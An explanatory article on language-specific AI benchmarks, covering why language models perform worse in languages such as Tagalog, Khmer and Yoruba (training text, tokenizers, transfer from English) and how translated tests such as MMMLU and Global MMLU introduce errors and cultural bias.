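# Language-specific benchmarks and AI competence in non-dominant languages

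## Which languages are left behind, and what a benchmark is

A language-specific benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that measures how well AI language models work in one language and reports that language's results separately. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue, answer or translate what a user types. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Language models work worse in most of the world's languages than in English. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 100 have enough digital text to meaningfully influence training. Twenty languages account for about 90% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of developers' training data.

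### Non-dominant and low-resource languages

A non-dominant language is any language outside the small group, led by English, that makes up most training text and gets most of developers' attention. A low-resource language is one with little digital text, little annotated data (text that people have labelled, for example as "this review is negative") or little software support. Thousands of languages are non-dominant, and their situations differ widely. Czech, for instance, is non-dominant but not short of text. It has about 10 million speakers, and Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) report in *M-GATE*, a benchmark of 30 languages, that it accounts for 1.15% of the pages in a 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, compared with 41% for English.

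Tagalog, the basis of the national language of the Philippines, is both non-dominant and low-resource. About 80 million people speak it, counting those who learned it as a second language, and it makes up 0.010% of the same snapshot. It has eight times as many speakers as Czech but less than a hundredth of the pages, or roughly one page per speaker for every 900 in Czech. Burkert and colleagues point to the Philippine internet, which is largely in English. The measure is rough because software guesses the language of each page. Many Filipinos write Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English that *Batayan*, a Filipino benchmark (Montalan, Layacan and colleagues, 2025), treats as part of ordinary usage, and the software may well label some Taglish pages as English. Even a tenfold undercount would leave Tagalog far behind Czech.

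Filipino, an official language of the Philippines, is a standardized form of Tagalog. Montalan and colleagues use the two names interchangeably, but Miranda, Aco and colleagues (2025) follow the national language commission and treat Filipino and Tagalog as separate in *FilBench*, another benchmark for Philippine languages.

Researchers do not agree on what "low-resource" means. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term and found that they base it on different things, including money and politics, the number of native speakers or trained linguists, the supply of data and software, and how much say a community has over the technology. The data shortage cited most often was a lack of labeled data. A language with many speakers can still be called low-resource, and some of the papers apply the term to Quechua while noting that millions speak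 it. Without a shared definition, it is hard to tell when a language stops being low-resource, and any claim that "low-resource languages have improved" depends on which languages its author put in the group.

### Resource tiers

Researchers usually deal with this by sorting languages into tiers. The best-known scheme, from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), classifies about 2,500 languages by how much unlabeled text and labeled data each has. It measures unlabeled text by the number of Wikipedia pages and labeled data by the number of datasets in two professional catalogs. The class names come from the paper, and the counts are as of 2020.

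| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Dahalo |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Cebuano |
| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Korean, Dutch |
| 5 | Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

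Class 0 contains 88% of the languages, which have virtually no unlabeled text and very little other data. Rising Star languages have a strong web presence but too little labeled data.

The scheme predates the current generation of language models, and the amount of web text in many languages has changed considerably since. Zamir and colleagues therefore re-sorted languages by their number of words in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection drawn from Common Crawl that covers more than 1,000 written languages. They class languages with up to 5 million words as extreme-low-resource, those with up to 2 billion as low, those with up to 100 billion as mid, and the rest as high. They use these tiers to choose a method. For low-resource languages, they continue training an existing model on text in the language, while for extreme-low-resource languages they forgo direct training and translate questions into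 English by machine. They call the boundaries indicative, and they too find that corpus size does not always match speaker numbers. Icelandic has a strong web presence despite having few speakers, while Saraiki has millions of speakers but lacks a strong web presence.

Burkert and colleagues rely more on judgment. They divide their 30 languages into three tiers of ten, based on each language's share of Common Crawl and ratings of its digital and institutional support. Korean is in the top tier despite having a smaller share than Czech, because every major laboratory invests in it. Tagalog is in the bottom tier, although Khmer, in the middle tier, has a slightly smaller share. They say the boundary between the middle and bottom tiers could reasonably be drawn elsewhere.

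A language's resource label depends on the scheme a paper uses. *MLAIRE* (2026), a protocol for testing multilingual search, follows the 2020 classes and calls class 3, which includes Tagalog, "mid-resource". *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) counts everything up to class 3 as low-resource. It also notes that several papers call Basque low-resource, though Basque is in class 4. A reader comparing two results for "low-resource languages" has to check which languages each one covers.

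### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark has four parts. The items are the questions or tasks. Each item has a reference answer, which the test's makers regard as correct. The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a number. The test procedure fixes whatever else could change that number, above all the exact wording of the prompt and how the tester extracts the answer from the model's output. Miranda and colleagues gave GPT-4o, then an OpenAI flagship model, six wordings of a request to translate the same documents from English into Filipino. Its scores ranged from 17.5 to 58.1 out of 100.

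Many other benchmarks copy the format of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Students gathered its 15,908 English questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options. The test set contains 14,079 of the questions.

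One of the high school mathematics questions illustrates how scoring works. It asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The reference answer is B, because the list includes both ends: 100 − 25 + 1 = 76. Option A is the result of forgetting to add 1. The tester's prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, shows up to five solved examples, then gives the question and ends with the word "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the tester compares only the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest. If the model gives A 0.30, B 0.55, C 0.10 and D 0.05, its answer is B, which earns one point. If A had the highest probability, the model would earn nothing, even if B were a close second. The overall score, called accuracy, is the share of questions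 answered correctly.

Blind guessing on a four-option test gets 25% on average. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9%. A test-taker who knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would average about the same score (25% + 75%/4 ≈ 44%). Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, which leading models have since passed.

The multiple-choice format is easy to adapt because a computer can grade it the same way in any language. Some teams translate MMLU's questions. Global MMLU is a collection of such translations, and FilBench takes 14,042 items from its Tagalog part. Other teams keep the format but write or collect new questions. FilBench also converts older Filipino datasets to multiple choice. In one item, a customer is "very disappointed kasi di gumana ang dalawa kung order" (because two orders did not work), and the model must choose *Negatibo*,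 *Neutral* or *Positibo*.

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without writing any Filipino. The 27 models that Miranda and colleagues tested averaged 86% on classification tasks of this sort and 17% on FilBench's translation tasks. The gap means little by itself because the two scores use different metrics (the translation score measures overlap with a reference text). The outputs are better evidence of trouble with writing, since models answered in the wrong language or translated a sentence and then kept going until they hit the length limit.

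### Which languages the benchmarks cover

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest count of tests outside English. The team retrieved 370,000 papers, dated from January 2021 to December 2024, from the computational-linguistics section of the preprint server arXiv. They used a small language model to filter out irrelevant papers based on their abstracts, then reviewed the rest by hand. That left 2,024 studies containing benchmarks, for which three of the authors recorded the languages, tasks, sources and translation method.

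They set out to exclude English benchmarks, but English still appeared most often, close to 1,000 times, because so many multilingual tests include it. Chinese, Spanish, French and German follow, and low-resource languages appear far less often. Five countries (China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States) account for at least 40% of the work. Most of the material is easy to get, with news supplying 17% and social media 13%, compared with 4.5% for health and 3.8% for law.

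Wu and colleagues left out machine-translation datasets, which probably makes low-resource languages look more neglected than they are, because translation is the task researchers most often use to test the smallest languages. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), a newer audit of 51 multilingual benchmarks, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues found that translation makes up 29% of all testing for class 0 languages.

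Their audit includes translation, but coverage is still thin. The 51 benchmarks draw on 242 datasets in 219 languages, about 3% of the languages people speak, and 36% of those languages appear in only one dataset, so results in them can't be checked against a second test. The ten languages in the top class have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task. Languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests for one to three, and almost none of these tests concern safety. South America is nearly absent. Oceanic languages are missing entirely, though benchmarks outside the audit have begun to cover them. M-GATE includes Fijian, and Zamir and colleagues published a Māori version of a short MMLU-style test.

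The two surveys' figures on translation seem to contradict each other, largely because they count different things. Wu and colleagues report that 61.4% of benchmarks use original, untranslated text, counting each study once, including the many that deal with one language. Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 56% of their material is translated from English, but they count every pairing of a dataset with a language, so a single English test translated into 50 languages counts 50 times. Both figures can be true, but the second is more informative about a small language, whose only test is often a translation of this kind.

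Wu and colleagues describe a cycle of neglect in which models do poorly in low-resource languages, researchers turn to languages where they can more easily demonstrate an improvement, and the gap widens. Many people who build language-specific benchmarks hope to reverse this cycle. They hope that a public score for Tagalog, for example, will show developers a gap that speakers already notice and developers may not, and that developers will then work to close it. Miranda and colleagues present FilBench as a way to drive progress on Filipino and to bring Philippine languages into model development. Montalan and colleagues released Batayan with a public leaderboard, a table ranking models by score, for much the same reason. This reasoning assumes that publishing a score for a language causes models to improve in it more, or sooner, than they otherwise would.

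## Why models do worse in non-dominant languages

A published score can lead to a better model only if developers can address what is holding back its performance in that language. Researchers point to four main causes. Some languages have little text for a model to learn from. The software that prepares text for a model splits some languages into far more pieces than English. What a model learns from English does not always carry over to other languages, and developers put more work into some languages than others. These causes usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

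### Training text

A language model learns mainly by predicting what comes next in a huge amount of text, so it gets far more practice in some languages than in others. The languages of low- and middle-income countries are scarce online even when hundreds of millions of people speak them, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026).

Burkert and colleagues measured how closely translation quality follows the amount of text available in a language. Models translated English sentences into each of 29 languages and back, and the researchers scored how much of the meaning survived on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared each language's average score across all the models with its share of pages in Common Crawl, a web archive. The correlation was 0.86, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. German, with 6% of the pages, averaged 0.88.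 Fijian, with 0.0001%, averaged 0.29, and Quechua (0.30) and Guarani (0.31) scored only slightly higher.

The calculation uses the logarithm of each share, so it depends on how many times larger one share is than another. German has about 60,000 times as many pages as Fijian, or nearly five tenfold steps, and it scores 0.59 higher, which is roughly 0.12 per step. If the pattern held exactly, a language would gain as much by growing from 0.001% of the archive to 0.01% as by growing from 0.1% to 1%, although the second change takes a hundred times more new text.

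Chang and Bafna (2025), in *ChiKhaPo*, found a similar curve when they asked models to translate single words, using dictionaries that cover 2,746 languages. They measured how much text each language has by its number of Wikipedia articles, and scores rose roughly with the logarithm of that number. Models scored badly in most low-resource languages, scores climbed steeply through the middle of the range, and the curve flattened for the languages with the most text. The six models are small and none is newer than 2024, so the scores are out of date. The relationship is probably more durable, since it appeared with another task and another measure of text.

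With a correlation this strong, the amount of text available in a language is a good predictor of how well models handle it. The correlation does not establish that text is the cause, because languages with many web pages tend to have richer speakers, better dictionaries, more professional translators, and more speakers who are customers of AI companies. Many are also related to English.

Burkert and colleagues checked whether family relationships between languages explain the result. The correlation was 0.86 among the ten languages that, like English, are Indo-European, and 0.84 among the other 19. When the researchers used one average per language family, it was 0.89. The pattern is therefore more than a difference between Indo-European languages and the others. These checks do not rule out wealth or commercial attention as explanations, since German and Assamese, both Indo-European, differ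 in those as well as in their amount of text.

The score also doesn't separate a model's own weakness in a language from that language's distance from English. If a model does worse in Japanese than in Spanish, users really do lose more meaning, but some of the loss comes from Japanese being further from English. Common Crawl is only a stand-in for training data, whose make-up the largest developers mostly keep private, and the software that labels its pages by language probably undercounts pages in scripts such as Khmer's. A comparison across 29 languages therefore cannot settle the question of cause. To do that, a developer would have to train the same model with and without extra text in one language.

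Maltese scores higher than its number of web pages would predict. It has about half a million speakers and makes up 0.003% of Common Crawl, the same share as Kinyarwanda. A straight line through Fijian and German would put its score near 0.47, but it averages around 0.74. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to institutional support and to curated parallel text, meaning documents in two languages that match sentence by sentence. Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which publishes its laws in both Maltese and English. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Parallel text is the most direct preparation for a translation task, so Maltese might stand out less on another kind of test. Maltese also uses the Latin alphabet and has borrowed heavily from Italian and English, which would help a model trained mostly on European languages.

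### Tokenizers

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. Developers build the tokenizer once, before training, from a large sample of text. The usual method starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in the sample, joins them into a new unit, and repeats this until it has a set number of units, about 200,000 for GPT-5. If the sample is mostly English, it joins "t" and "h" early, then forms "the", and eventually makes whole words such as "yesterday" into single tokens.

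When a language is rare in the text used to build a tokenizer, few of its character sequences occur often enough to become single tokens, so its words stay split into pieces. In the worst case, each byte becomes a token. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a Khmer character takes three, so a five-character Khmer word can take up to 15 tokens where a common English word takes one. The vocabulary does not change once it is built. Every later request in that language therefore needs the extra tokens, and users can avoid them only by choosing another model (Somide, 2026, *The African Language Tax*).

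Burkert and colleagues compared tokenizers by sending the same Khmer sentences to different companies' models and recording the number of tokens. The token counts below are derived from their figures and rounded to the nearest ten.

| Tokenizer | Tokens for 1,000 characters of English | Tokens for 1,000 characters of Khmer | Khmer relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini, Gemma) | 230 | 500 | 2.2 |
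| OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | 210 | 630 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4.5, 4.6) | 240 | 1,120 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4.7, 4.8) | 320 | 1,130 | 3.5 |
| Mistral | 220 | 2,850 | 13.1 |

Mistral's tokenizer splits the same Khmer text into almost six times as many tokens as Google's does, although the two are nearly equal on English. Mistral's uses 2.85 tokens per Khmer character, close to the maximum of three, so its vocabulary must contain almost no Khmer sequences.

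In the last column, Khmer text takes 4.7 times as many tokens as English with Anthropic's older tokenizer and 3.5 times as many with the newer one. The ratio fell because the newer tokenizer uses more tokens for English, while the count for Khmer did not fall.

Comparisons between scripts need even more care. Burkert and colleagues compare tokens per character because their sentences differ from language to language, and they warn against reading the ratios as the relative number of tokens needed for the same document. Google's tokenizer uses 3.2 times as many tokens per character for Chinese as for English, which makes Chinese look worse off than Khmer. But a Chinese character carries much more meaning than a Latin letter, so a Chinese text needs far fewer characters and the real difference in tokens is much smaller. Comparing tokenizers on one language avoids the problem, because every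 tokenizer processes identical text.

Other researchers compare languages by counting tokens in translations of the same sentences. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) does this for 25 languages of India. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, Hindi needed 1.57 times as many tokens as English, Odia 5.01 times, and Santali, in the Ol Chiki script, 13.7 times. Somide measured African languages with about 2,000 professionally translated sentences. On GPT-5's tokenizer, the median language needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English, Amharic 7.4 times, and Bambara, in the N'Ko script, 8.9 times.

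Somide's ratios are per word, which exaggerates how many extra tokens some languages need. In Swahili, "I love you" is one word, *ninakupenda*. If a tokenizer split it into four tokens and gave each English word one token, Swahili would take four times as many tokens per word but only a third more for the same meaning.

The number of tokens a text needs depends on more than its script. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 Python programming questions into five languages and found that Yoruba needed 2.37 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokenizer, while Bengali needed 1.56 times as many. Yoruba uses Latin letters, but with tone marks that rarely occur in English. On two other companies' tokenizers, Bengali needed 4.5 times as many tokens as English.

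Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so speakers of these languages pay more for the same service. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* estimates from list prices that a customer-support bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about 57,000 rupees in English and 103,000 in Marathi. Answers also take longer to produce, and less text fits into the model's working memory, which has a fixed size in tokens. By Roy and colleagues' figures, 128,000 tokens of Bengali hold only as much content as 82,000 tokens of English.

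It is less clear whether needing more tokens also makes answers worse, though there is some reason to expect it. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* tested nine tokenizers on Hindi and Marathi and found that, for each one, at most 35% of the cuts within words fell between meaningful parts, such as between "help" and "ful". A model then has to learn what combinations of arbitrary fragments mean from a small amount of text. But Fijian, Quechua and Guarani, which had the lowest translation scores, all use the Latin alphabet, which usually requires far fewer extra tokens than the Khmer or Amharic scripts. Their low scores are more likely due to a lack of text.

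### Transfer from English

A model can use a fact it learned in one language to answer questions in another. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and transforms these lists through many layers of calculation. Words with similar meanings in different languages tend to end up with similar lists, partly because people use them in similar contexts. For example, a model that has learned from English text that insulin lowers blood sugar can answer a question about this in Kazakh if it links the Kazakh words to the same internal representation and can express the result in Kazakh. *Native Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Low-Resource Southeast Asian Languages* (Lim, Tjhi and Chieu, 2026) summarizes earlier work suggesting that models often settle on an answer in a form close to English before they write it in the user's language.

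A model can do worse in a non-dominant language because it misreads the question, because it writes the answer badly, or because the knowledge it needs never appeared in English text. Writing seems to be harder than reading. When Chang and Bafna tested word translation, models did better translating into English than out of it, and the direction of translation was one of the strongest predictors of a score. In one example, a model asked for the Basque equivalent of "win" gave *ganar*, which is Spanish.

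Grammar is a clear example of knowledge that models can't get from English text. Fijian has one verb form for eating in general, *kana*, and another for eating something in particular, *kania*, while English uses "eat" for both. Burkert and colleagues tested models on rules of this kind, and more than half did no better than chance. This result doesn't measure how often transfer fails in ordinary use, because linguists kept only sentences that at least two models had already got wrong. The models they rechecked did well on grammatical errors that the linguists had not selected for difficulty.

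*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested transfer more directly in Kazakh, which has about 19 million speakers, and Mongolian, which has about 6 million. The test has 50 questions, 20 of them about Kazakh or Mongolian culture. People translated each question into English, Kazakh and Mongolian, and eight models answered all three versions. The models also answered the Kazakh and Mongolian versions a second time, with a prompt telling them to translate the question into English, answer it in English, and translate the answer back. This produced 2,000 answers in total. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded them for accuracy, fluency and completeness against an answer sheet, and the table gives the percentage of available points.

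| Models | English | Kazakh | Kazakh through English | Mongolian | Mongolian through English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained mainly on English | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Two trained on much Chinese as well | 91.2 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 79.7 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| All eight | 90.7 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 |

Beibitkhan reports overall gaps of 13.8 points for Kazakh and 16.7 for Mongolian. A single model, Aya Expanse, accounts for about 60% of each, though Beibitkhan describes the gaps as a consistent pattern. Aya Expanse often answered the Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, a related language, and its Mongolian was garbled. Without it, the average gaps are about 6 and 8 points, and the five models trained mainly on English lose only 4 to 5. Beibitkhan describes Aya Expanse as trained for more than 100 languages, but the paper cited for this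 describes Aya 101, an earlier model. Aya Expanse targets 23 languages, which don't include Kazakh or Mongolian, so its poor results are expected and are weak evidence against multilingual training.

The other seven models wrote fluently but lost their points on content. Aya Expanse's low totals limit how high its fluency marks could be, so the others must have averaged at least 95% for fluency in Kazakh and 98% in Mongolian. A reader who judges an answer by how natural it sounds would not notice the problems with content.

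Translating into English first helped the two models trained on much Chinese, by 2 and 4 points, and slightly hurt the five trained mainly on English. Beibitkhan suggests that the English-trained models already work through English internally, so an explicit translation only adds a chance of error. The differences fit this explanation but are too small to establish it. A gain of 4 points over 100 answers is about four more fully correct answers, and a different set of 50 questions could erase it.

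Most recent models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and in many languages those steps also drift into English. Lim and colleagues tested the extent of this drift with the 30 problems of a 2025 American mathematics competition, translated into Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, five attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

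In the five Southeast Asian languages, the model solved 83% to 87% of the problems, about as many as in English. When the researchers counted only solutions whose reasoning stayed in the language of the question, the figure fell to 0% in all five languages, while English stayed at 87% and Chinese fell from 73% to 63%. Two other small models also scored 0% in all five. The rule was strict: another model examined a passage from late in the reasoning and, if it found any mixture of languages, classified the reasoning as English or Chinese. The zero scores therefore show that the models never completed a correct solution without switching languages, but they don't show that the models could not reason in Thai at all.

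Lim and colleagues attribute the drift to models having far more English training material, which leads them to use English when a problem in another language gets hard. Further training with reinforcement learning does not easily correct this, because it strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that reached the right answer. If the model almost never solves a hard problem entirely in Thai, training has almost no successful Thai attempts to reinforce, and the model continues to use English.

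For a user who wants only the answer, this transfer works well. The drift matters more to a student who wants to follow the steps, or to anyone who has to check them. Mathematics is also close to the best case for transfer, since the content of a problem hardly changes between languages. The same drift would probably do more harm on a question about Thai inheritance law, where the relevant text is mostly in Thai.

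Lim and colleagues then retrained the model on 70,000 mathematics questions, using its own worked solutions after another model had translated them. The retrained model solved 43% (Tamil) to 73% (Indonesian and Vietnamese) of the problems while working entirely in the language of the question. But it was less accurate overall than before retraining, even when working in any language was allowed. Its average across all seven languages, including English, fell from 83% to 74%, and its score in Tamil fell from 83% to 50%. So English had been partly making up for weakness in the other languages, and a developer who forces a model to stop using it should expect some loss of accuracy.

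### Post-training and commercial attention

After the first pass over raw text, developers put a model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and behave as they intend, in the languages they choose. Burkert and colleagues ranked Korean above Czech because of this kind of investment. They say that every leading laboratory does dedicated post-training and testing in Korean and Arabic, that Czech and Indonesian do not get the same treatment, and that some laboratories leave certain languages' data out entirely while others invest in them. They cite no source for these claims, which are plausible but hard for outsiders to check because developers seldom publish a breakdown of post-training by language.

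There is some indirect evidence that developer support affects how well models do in a language. Chang and Bafna fitted a statistical model to predict a system's performance in a language, and official support from the developer was among the best predictors, alongside the amount of text available. Developers tend to support languages that already have plenty of text, so the two effects are hard to separate, but support seems to help predict performance even when the amount of text is taken into account.

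Much of the public web is open to all AI companies, so when their models differ sharply on one language, the amount of text that exists can't be the whole reason. The Khmer token counts are the clearest example, because a tokenizer's vocabulary is a design choice that has little to do with how capable the model is. Among the tokenizers Somide tested, Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer was the best for African languages, averaging 2.38 times as many tokens per word as English. An older OpenAI tokenizer, from the time of GPT-4, averaged 3.31 times as many.

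The retraining experiment in Southeast Asian languages took 625 hours on a machine with four graphics processors, which is very little computing by the standards of a large developer. It changed the model's behavior in five regional languages at once. A larger model would take more computing to retrain, and the loss of accuracy in Tamil is a reason for caution. Still, the experiment suggests that at least one of the gaps persists mainly because few developers have tried to close it.

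### What more data would fix

Adding text would help most in the languages that have the least. If the Common Crawl pattern is causal, doubling Fijian's share would raise its score by roughly 0.04, about as much as doubling German's, with a tiny fraction of the text. But people would have to write that text, and Fijian has only about 350,000 speakers. Tagalog has far more speakers, but much of what they put online is in English. The case of Maltese suggests that good translations, matched sentence by sentence, help more than the same number of ordinary web pages. Text in the language is also the only remedy where the knowledge is missing from English, as with local law or customs.

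Training on more ordinary web text may do little to improve a model's grammar. Burkert and colleagues found that models lean toward accepting ungrammatical sentences. They suspect this is because native speakers often make many of the same errors, so the models have seen them many times. A larger sample of the web would contain the same errors. Edited prose, or sentences that linguists have marked as right or wrong, would be better training data.

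Training an existing model on more text in a language doesn't change its tokenizer. Developers have to build a new vocabulary from a sample that contains more of the language, and they usually do this only when they start a new generation of models. Even a new vocabulary doesn't eliminate the gap, since in Somide's tests every tokenizer used more tokens for every African language than for English.

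The kind of training data seems to matter more than the amount for reducing a model's drift into English while it reasons. Lim and colleagues' model, retrained on 70,000 mathematics questions, solved 57% of the competition problems in Filipino without switching languages. A model of similar size, which its developers had trained on 9 million examples in English and Southeast Asian languages, solved 17% under the same condition. The two may differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that worked solutions in the language help more than a much larger quantity of general material.

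Even with equal data, tokenizers and effort, some gap would probably remain in translation between English and a distant language, because the two languages divide up meaning differently. No one has measured how large the gap would be.

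## Building a test by translating an English one

The quickest way to get a test in another language is to translate an existing one, usually an English test and often MMLU. Translation costs far less than writing thousands of new questions, but a model may then fail a question because the translation is wrong rather than because the model is weak in the language. A developer who can't tell which is the cause has little reason to act on a low score.

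### The steps

A team first picks a source test whose questions make sense to readers of the new language. Algebra problems usually do, but questions about US history often don't. Even a good translator can't translate some tasks. Word in Context, for example, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about money and in one about a river. Many languages use separate words for these meanings, so the translated sentences have no shared word to ask about. *Generative Model for Less-Resourced Language with 1 billion parameters* (2024), which describes a Slovene model, lists Word in Context as a task that people have to rewrite for Slovene.

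The team then translates the questions, either with software or by hiring professionals. Software is cheaper and faster, and it covers many languages at once. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate MMLU into 41 languages. They avoided translating with a language model because models tend to favor text they generated themselves, which could give the translating model an unfair advantage on the test.

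Next, native speakers edit the translations. Singh and colleagues showed reviewers each English question beside its translation and asked them to correct any translation that did not capture the original's intent. Corrections can be small. In a Latvian example from *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues, 2025), the editor changed the endings of all four answer options to match the grammar of the question.

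The team also has to check that each reference answer is still correct. A translated test normally keeps the English answer key, so if the translation changes which option is right, the test marks correct answers wrong. The team can catch this by having a native speaker answer the translated questions without seeing the key, then reviewing every answer that disagrees with it.

Finally, the team releases the questions and answer key, along with the prompt and the rule for reading a model's answer. The prompt and the rule need translating too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's software finds a model's answer by searching for translations of "Answer" in the language of the test.

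### The same questions in every language

The arguments for translation are that it costs little and that it gives every language the same questions, so their scores can be compared. If a Yoruba score came from a Nigerian school exam and an English score from an American one, a gap between them might only mean that one exam was harder.

For its *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI hired professional translators to put the MMLU test questions into 14 languages. It had used translation software for GPT-4, and it says that human translators give it more confidence in the results, especially for languages like Yoruba. OpenAI made the translations public in September 2024 (Makaryan, *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages*, 2024). The dataset is called MMMLU, for multilingual MMLU. The table gives the percentage of questions that three OpenAI models answered correctly in five of the languages.

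| Model | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0 | 77.4 | 69.2 | 61.9 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 84.9 | 80.6 | 77.1 | 62.0 |
| o1 | 92.3 | 89.9 | 88.3 | 85.4 | 75.4 |

The gap between English and Yoruba scores shrinks from 36 points for GPT-4o mini, the smallest model, to 17 for o1, partly because English scores have less room to rise. But all three models got about three times as many questions wrong in Yoruba as in English. Some of the Yoruba errors may come from the translation, because a badly translated question counts against every model.

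MMMLU no longer separates the best models well. o1 already scored between 87% and 90% in 12 of the 14 languages, and in 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5's results on a 13-language version as generally on par with those of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA*, which presents a newer test for Indian languages, calls MMMLU saturated, meaning top models cluster near the highest scores.

### How translation changes a question

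A translation can change a question's difficulty or its correct answer, and an invented question can show both:

How many millions are there in a billion? (A) 100 (B) 1,000 (C) 10,000 (D) 1,000,000

Suppose an English multiple-choice question asks how many millions make a billion, and the answer is B, a thousand. Translation software might render "billion" as *billón*, the Spanish word that looks most like it. But *billón* means a million millions, so the right answer to the Spanish question is D, a million. If the answer key is still B, a model that knows Spanish well loses the point, while a model that reads *billón* as the English "billion" gains it. A careful translator would write *mil millones*, the usual Spanish for a billion, which literally means "a thousand millions". That makes B correct again, but the question now contains its own answer, so the team would do best to drop it.

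Grammar can reveal answers in the same way. In one of the English language-understanding tests in *SuperGLUE*, the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The ball hit the window and it broke." In Slovene, the form of "broke" shows the gender of its subject, and the words for ball and window have different genders, so the verb shows which one broke. The *Slovene SuperGLUE Benchmark* (2022) reports that the best Slovene model beat the English models on this test, and suggests that verb forms like these made some items easier.

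Icelandic tests contain many translation errors. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues reviewed the tests used in the two public leaderboards for Icelandic. One is the Icelandic part of Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants. In one question the correct answer is the country Turkey, but the Icelandic option is *kalkúnn*, which means the bird.

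Other errors come from two groups' machine translations of a set of American grade-school science questions. In one version, the software replaced people's names with Icelandic ones, so Louis Pasteur became Louis Guðmundsson in a question about his process for reducing bacteria in milk. It also invented an Icelandic word for "biflagellate" (having two flagella). The other version leaves that term in English, mistranslates "protist" in the same sentence, and has an item that consists only of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

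The turkey error is surprising because *The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that fluent experts did all the translation without software. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that some translators used it anyway, since no one fluent in both languages would confuse the two words. Translations therefore need a separate check even when people are hired to produce them.

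A question can also be translated accurately and still be unfair. Etori and colleagues translated an MMLU question about what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492, according to the children's rhyme. The options are calm, blue, windy and really big. The answer is "blue" because that is the word in the English rhyme, and a reader of Latvian or Giriama, a language of Kenya, can't work that out from the translation.

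### Questions that assume an American reader

Singh and colleagues measured how much of MMLU depends on knowledge of this kind. They drew 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and 200 annotators reviewed them in English. The annotators marked whether answering correctly required knowledge of a particular culture, a particular region, or a dialect of English. At least three people read each question, and a mark counted if at least half of them applied it. Questions with at least one counted mark went into a culturally specific set and the rest into a neutral set. The labels apply to all 42 languages in the collection, including English, because the questions are the same in each.

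The culturally specific set contains 792 questions, or 28% of the sample. Most are about the United States or Europe. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, and North America and Europe accounted for 64.5% and 20.4% of the region labels. Culturally specific questions make up 68% of the sample in the humanities, 5% in medicine, and about 2% in science and mathematics. Every sampled question in the subject Moral Scenarios counts as culturally specific because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

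Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on the full sample, on the neutral questions alone and on the culturally specific questions alone. Compared with the full sample, the neutral questions produced an average of 3.4 rank changes per language, totaling 3.7 positions. The culturally specific questions produced 5.7 changes, totaling 7.3 positions. They conclude that translated MMLU distorts rankings, and recommend reporting results on the two sets separately.

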